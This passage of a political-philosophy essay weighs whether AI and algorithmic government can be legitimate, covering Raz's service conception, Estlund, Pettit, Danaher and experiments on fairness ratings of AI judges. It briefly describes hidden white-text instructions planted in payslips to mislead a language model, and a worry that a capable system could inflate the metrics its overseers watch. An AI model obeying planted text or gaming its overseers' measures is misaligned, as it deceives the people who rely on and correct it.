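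Engel makes a good case for using AI here. Weak enforcement often fails some groups more than others, which adds discrimination to the original problem. Noncompliance also spreads, because people who would willingly follow a rule stop when they see others getting away with breaking it. Much of the trouble is that checking is expensive, and language models can make it far cheaper. Once employers keep pay and shift records in digital form, a program could compare all of them every week. A government could even make firms prove that they comply before they run their payroll, or it could send inspectors only to the few firms that are probably cheating.

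Better enforcement would help representation too. People who voted for higher wages get little for their votes if employers ignore the law.

People will try to fool the program. Engel describes hiding an instruction in white type on a white background, where a language model reads it but a human supervisor doesn't. An employer could put one in a payslip. Departments can probably learn to catch tricks like this, but they also have to decide what counts as a good result. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the American tax agency audited Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of everyone else, although it does not record anyone's race. Much of the gap arose because its software selected mainly for wrongly claimed tax credits. Software that selected for the largest sums of unpaid tax would have chosen quite different people. Either is a defensible aim for good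 tax enforcement, and a program could be very accurate at either.

### When a reliable machine would deserve obedience

Joseph Raz's test for authority, the service conception, gives the argument from results a philosophical basis. A program would pass it if people acted better on the reasons they already have by following the program than by deciding for themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a legitimate authority's directives then replace people's own weighing of those reasons instead of giving them one more reason to weigh.

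Claimants have a reason to repay only the benefits they weren't entitled to. Suppose Marta's neighbour, who has a fixed salary, can work out correctly whether he owes money in 80 cases out of 100, while the office's program gets 98 right. If he follows his own calculation whenever it differs from the program's letter, he will be right in 80 cases, just as if he had never received the letters. To benefit from the program's accuracy, he has to accept the letter's answer in place of his own.

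Marta is in a different position, because the program handles irregular shifts badly and she keeps careful records.

| Claimant | Right by own sums | Right by following the program | Should defer, on Raz's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour with a fixed salary | 80% | 98% | Yes |
| Marta, with irregular shifts | 85% | 75% | No |

If one claimant in ten is like Marta, the office can truthfully report that its program is right almost 96 per cent of the time, but she still has no reason to defer to it. Raz accepted that authority could be legitimate over some people and not others. He thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, even if most people are. States claim the same authority over everyone, so in his view they generally claim more than they have.

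Raz also left room for people to reject clear mistakes, even small ones. If only one figure in a long column includes a fraction and the total is a whole number, you can see that the total is wrong without adding it up. An Australian who had no job in a particular fortnight could see just as easily that Robodebt had wrongly credited her with $1,000 in wages for that period.

Even if a program passed Raz's test for everybody, it might not be the authority. Raz held that a directive can bind people only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of what they should do. A program's output may be nobody's view, just as a thermometer reading is nobody's view, but the office that issues the directive does have one. Raz's account therefore supports an office that uses good software, and more strongly as the software improves, but it gives much less support to a program that rules without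 such an office.

### Correct, but not in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund put the main objection as a question to the expert: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepted that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know the answers better than others. He used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that those people therefore have a right to rule. In his view, a state may force people to obey only on grounds acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably doubt any list of who is wise enough to rule. The educated people on such a list might share biases that nobody has noticed.

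The objection has less force against a program that adds up payslips, because anyone who can check a sample has no reasonable grounds to deny that the sums are correct. But people can reasonably deny that a program sets the right threshold for how much hardship entitles someone to help, because they disagree about what would make an answer right. Results still matter on Estlund's account, which holds that democratic decisions bind people partly because democracy tends to do better than chance.

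Suppose villagers receive an instruction to leave from a very accurate flood-prediction program. They would be foolish to ignore it, and Raz might say that the program's record gives them a duty to go. But even if they have that duty, only someone with the right to make laws can create a fine for staying.

A parliament could therefore answer much of Estlund's objection by passing a law that sets the program's task and limits. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, separates the questions of what power is used for, how it is used and who holds it, much as Stone and Mittelstadt do. Good results bear mainly on the first question.

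Philip Pettit would still worry about what happens after the vote. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with you arbitrarily, whether or not they use it. One of his examples is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her in almost everything. She can do as she likes only while he is willing to let her. Rost points out that a perfectly benevolent machine ruler would dominate people in the same way if they could not effectively contest what it did.

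For ordinary benefits software, Pettit's idea can support automation. A published formula doesn't have the arbitrary power over Marta of a caseworker who could lose her form because she was rude on the telephone. But anyone who can quietly change the formula has that power over every claimant at once. Pettit suggests asking whether people who lose can blame tough luck rather than a hostile will. Marta could do so if she could read the rule, nobody could alter it without public notice, and a tribunal could overturn its result, even if the program were no more accurate than before.

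### Whether anyone can judge the record

The argument from results assumes that someone can tell whether the results are good. Rost thinks Raz offers the most promising route to legitimacy for AI in government, because citizens could judge an AI's record without following its reasoning. They already judge central banks this way, since anyone can compare inflation with the target, even though few people understand a bank's models.

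An office's claim about the accuracy of its benefits program is fairly easy to check. If the office says the program is wrong 2 per cent of the time, auditors who rework 500 random cases should find about ten mistakes. If they find 25, the office's figure is almost certainly too low. The auditors need payslips and time, but they don't need to understand the model.

Judging results would be much harder if a program set a country's pension age, housing policy and interest rates together, because there would be no second country without the program to compare. Rost also worries about systems far more capable than the people they govern. Such a system could predict which figures its overseers will look at and improve those in particular. It might also be the only one able to determine whether the figures still measure what people care about, so its overseers would have to trust its advice on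 what to check.

Rost distinguishes this problem from secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, although its maker kept the method secret. The court required written warnings about the program's limits. Disclosing the method could remove that kind of opacity, but disclosure would not make reasoning understandable if no human could follow it. Rost considers only this second kind of opacity a structural failure of legitimacy.

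People can sometimes check the results of reasoning they cannot follow. Nobody can follow every calculation a chess program makes, but anyone can see who won. Raz's test cannot be applied when people can neither follow the reasoning nor measure the results. Ministers could avoid this problem by giving programs only tasks whose results outsiders can measure. That would be a serious limitation, because it would exclude decisions such as taking a child into care, where nobody ever learns what would have happened if the child had stayed at home.

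### The argument from opacity

John Danaher sets a stricter standard, on which people must be able to understand the decision and not just its record. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people take part in decisions. He fears that governments will adopt such systems because they work and only later find that nobody understands them. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

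1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise is compatible with Danaher's view that procedure and results both matter. He thinks a process that treated everyone with respect but reliably ended in disaster would be bad. He also rejects caring only about results, because that could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate.

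How much people must understand is less clear. Danaher argues that it is not enough for people to know only that a tax program picks out likely evaders. He says a state that respects its citizens as moral equals must let them examine the factors the program uses, though not every detail. Most states offered less than this before they had computers, since tax agencies have long kept their reasons for choosing audits secret so that evaders can't plan around them. It may be enough that an auditor or a court can examine the factors on everyone's behalf.

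But then the public has to trust the auditor. Two common remedies, publishing how a system works and telling people what would have changed their result, are meant to empower people. *Beyond transparency*, a paper on democratic control of algorithms, argues that they have a similar problem because both create new kinds of dependence among AI experts, officials and the public.

Danaher supports the second premise with three reasons why opaque systems are hard to avoid. Companies and governments keep many of them secret. Machine learning produces rules that programmers often can't explain. And each new program builds on older ones written by other people, so someone who understood one layer might not understand the whole. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns goods to whatever shelf has space. The workers know why the system exists, but they can't find anything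 without its directions.

The premise that algorithms are opaque is true of many learned models but not of every algorithm. A published rent formula is easier to understand than a caseworker's habits. Engel notes that human brains are at least as opaque as language models, although people have had thousands of years of practice dealing with one another. Danaher also considers the reply that the real rulers are the people who design the system. He answers that systems can also develop beyond what their designers understand, and that rule by a few programmers would raise Estlund's problem again.

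Danaher calls government by algorithm a threat to legitimacy, but he stops short of calling it illegitimate. He weighs the threat against better results and sometimes fairer procedures. He cites, without fully endorsing, the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that computers could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. For such reasons, he would not simply block these systems. But he doubts that any one remedy, from human review to physically integrating people with machines, would preserve human understanding of them, although several together might.

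Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that Danaher has oversimplified, because opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to breach its duties to the public or the public's rights. For example, a minister who hides her reasons for closing a hospital wrongs the patients because she owed them an explanation. Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so anyone who thinks their rule would be illegitimate needs another reason.

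The first half of this seems right. Nobody minds that a ministry's spam filter is opaque, presumably because nobody has a right to know how it works. The second half matters only if the program has replaced everyone who owed the duties. When a benefits office refuses Marta, it owes her reasons whether or not a program made the decision, and it breaks that duty if it has bought a program that can't supply them. The gap Volkov describes would exist only in a state where no one was left to owe such duties, and Estlund's and Pettit's objections would apply to that state anyway.

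### Paying for a say

Whether people would regard such a government as legitimate is a separate, descriptive question, and researchers have begun to test it. Engel reports a laboratory experiment with Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale (2024) on whether taxpayers care more about having a say or about the outcome. Participants earned a fixed sum by doing tedious work and were supposed to pay 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. The researchers chose the list so that most of the students taking part would support some of the organisations but not others. By default, chance decided who got the money. Participants could pay a small amount to switch to a vote, under one of three rules:

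- the most popular organisation received everything
- the three most popular shared the money
- an organisation's share grew with its votes

The more influence a rule gave each participant, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most participants believed, correctly, that other people would vote for organisations they themselves found acceptable. The researchers concluded that participants were buying influence to send the money where they wanted it to go, rather than for the sake of participating.

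If voters think the same way, a government that reliably gave them what they wanted might be able to take away some of their influence without much protest. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the alternative to voting was a lottery, which doesn't reliably give people what they want. A closer test would let participants choose between a vote and a program that was good at predicting which organisations they liked.

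### Judges, programs and signatures

In a larger group of experiments, people rate how fair a decision seems when a person or a machine has made it. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), found in two experiments that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. Doubts about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to contribute more to the gap than doubts about whether the parties could speak or whether the judge understood them. This is awkward for Pasquale's view that people need a judge who knows from experience what it is like to lose an income, since much of the public may just want a judge who is careful and accurate.

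People do not necessarily prefer officials who decide without a machine's help. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) described decisions about policing, school admissions and placing refugees, and varied how much of the work a machine did. Participants gave the highest ratings to officials who used a machine's predictions but stayed closely involved, and the lowest to machines that decided alone. Beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment with 264 participants, also found that people rated AI judges as less fair than ordinary judges, but rated judges who used AI as about as fair.

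The official may not have to do much. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The fairness gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. It closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a badly flawed algorithm look legitimate.

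Explaining an automated decision can make it seem fairer by as much as having an official sign it. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, since published in a journal, surveyed 4,250 people in Germany, chosen to match the population by age, gender and education. Each participant read three letters, which refused an asylum seeker's request to move nearer his sister, a mother's application for a daycare place, and a student's application for a master's course. Some participants received letters signed by an official, and others received letters stating that the decision was fully automated. The letters also included one of five kinds of explanation. Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

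Their regression results imply the following differences from an official who gave no reasons, in points on that scale:

| Explanation in the letter | Official | Program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "The applicable regulations" decided the matter | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| The rule, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| The rule, and why this person was refused | +0.82 | +0.64 |

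Reasons specific to the person's case raised ratings for both officials and programs, but they helped programs more. A program that gave such reasons scored higher than an official who cited only the regulations. When individual reasons were given, almost no gap remained between officials and programs for the master's course, while a gap of about a third of a point or slightly less remained for daycare.

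### Why acceptance does not settle the matter

The second row of that table is a problem for anyone who treats such ratings as a measure of rightfulness. Adding a sentence that the office had followed the applicable regulations raised the rating of officials by 0.40 points and of programs by 0.30, though it gave the mother no information about her daycare place. Including that sentence in its letters does not give an office a better right to refuse people.

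The reasons in the experiment also came from the researchers rather than a working system, so participants could not check whether they were true. A well-written false reason would presumably have scored just as well. Real claimants can sometimes spot a false reason because they know which shifts they worked.

The ratings are no better as evidence against machines. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions, for example in traffic control, and others in which people avoided algorithms that did at least as well as humans. If disapproval were enough to make a program illegitimate, a speed camera might be legitimate and an equally accurate benefits program might not, just because people are used to cameras.

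Averages can also hide the views of the people whose opinion matters most. A system can have the approval of 80 per cent of people in a survey and still treat the other 20 per cent very badly. Black liberals were the group least reassured by a human reviewer, and they may have had good reasons to doubt that a judge's presence would protect them. The philosopher Tommie Shelby, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, points out that oppressed minorities often see institutions as illegitimate because they rightly see that the social order is unjust.

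Beetham judges governments by their own society's standards, so he would use the experiments to find out what those standards are. The first robot-judge study suggests that people want accuracy and thoroughness, but the later one found that a token review satisfied most of them. The findings are consistent if many people take a human's presence as a sign of care and don't think much about how the review works. In that case, they would approve of a token review that failed their own standard, and an office that relied on it would risk losing their approval once a scandal made them look more closely.

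Offices do need acceptance, however. Engel reports that the most important reason people follow almost any law is how they, or those close to them, feel the authorities have treated them. Abiri regards accuracy in public agencies as necessary but insufficient, and wants the law to treat reasons, participation and review as equally basic requirements. Giving reasons looks the most worthwhile of these, because reasons can win acceptance and also help people catch mistakes, provided they are true and specific. The experiments so far have measured only acceptance. A benefits office could test both effects by sending claimants different kinds of explanation with real decisions. It would then recheck a random sample of the files itself and compare how many wrongly refused claimants in each group noticed the mistake and got it corrected.
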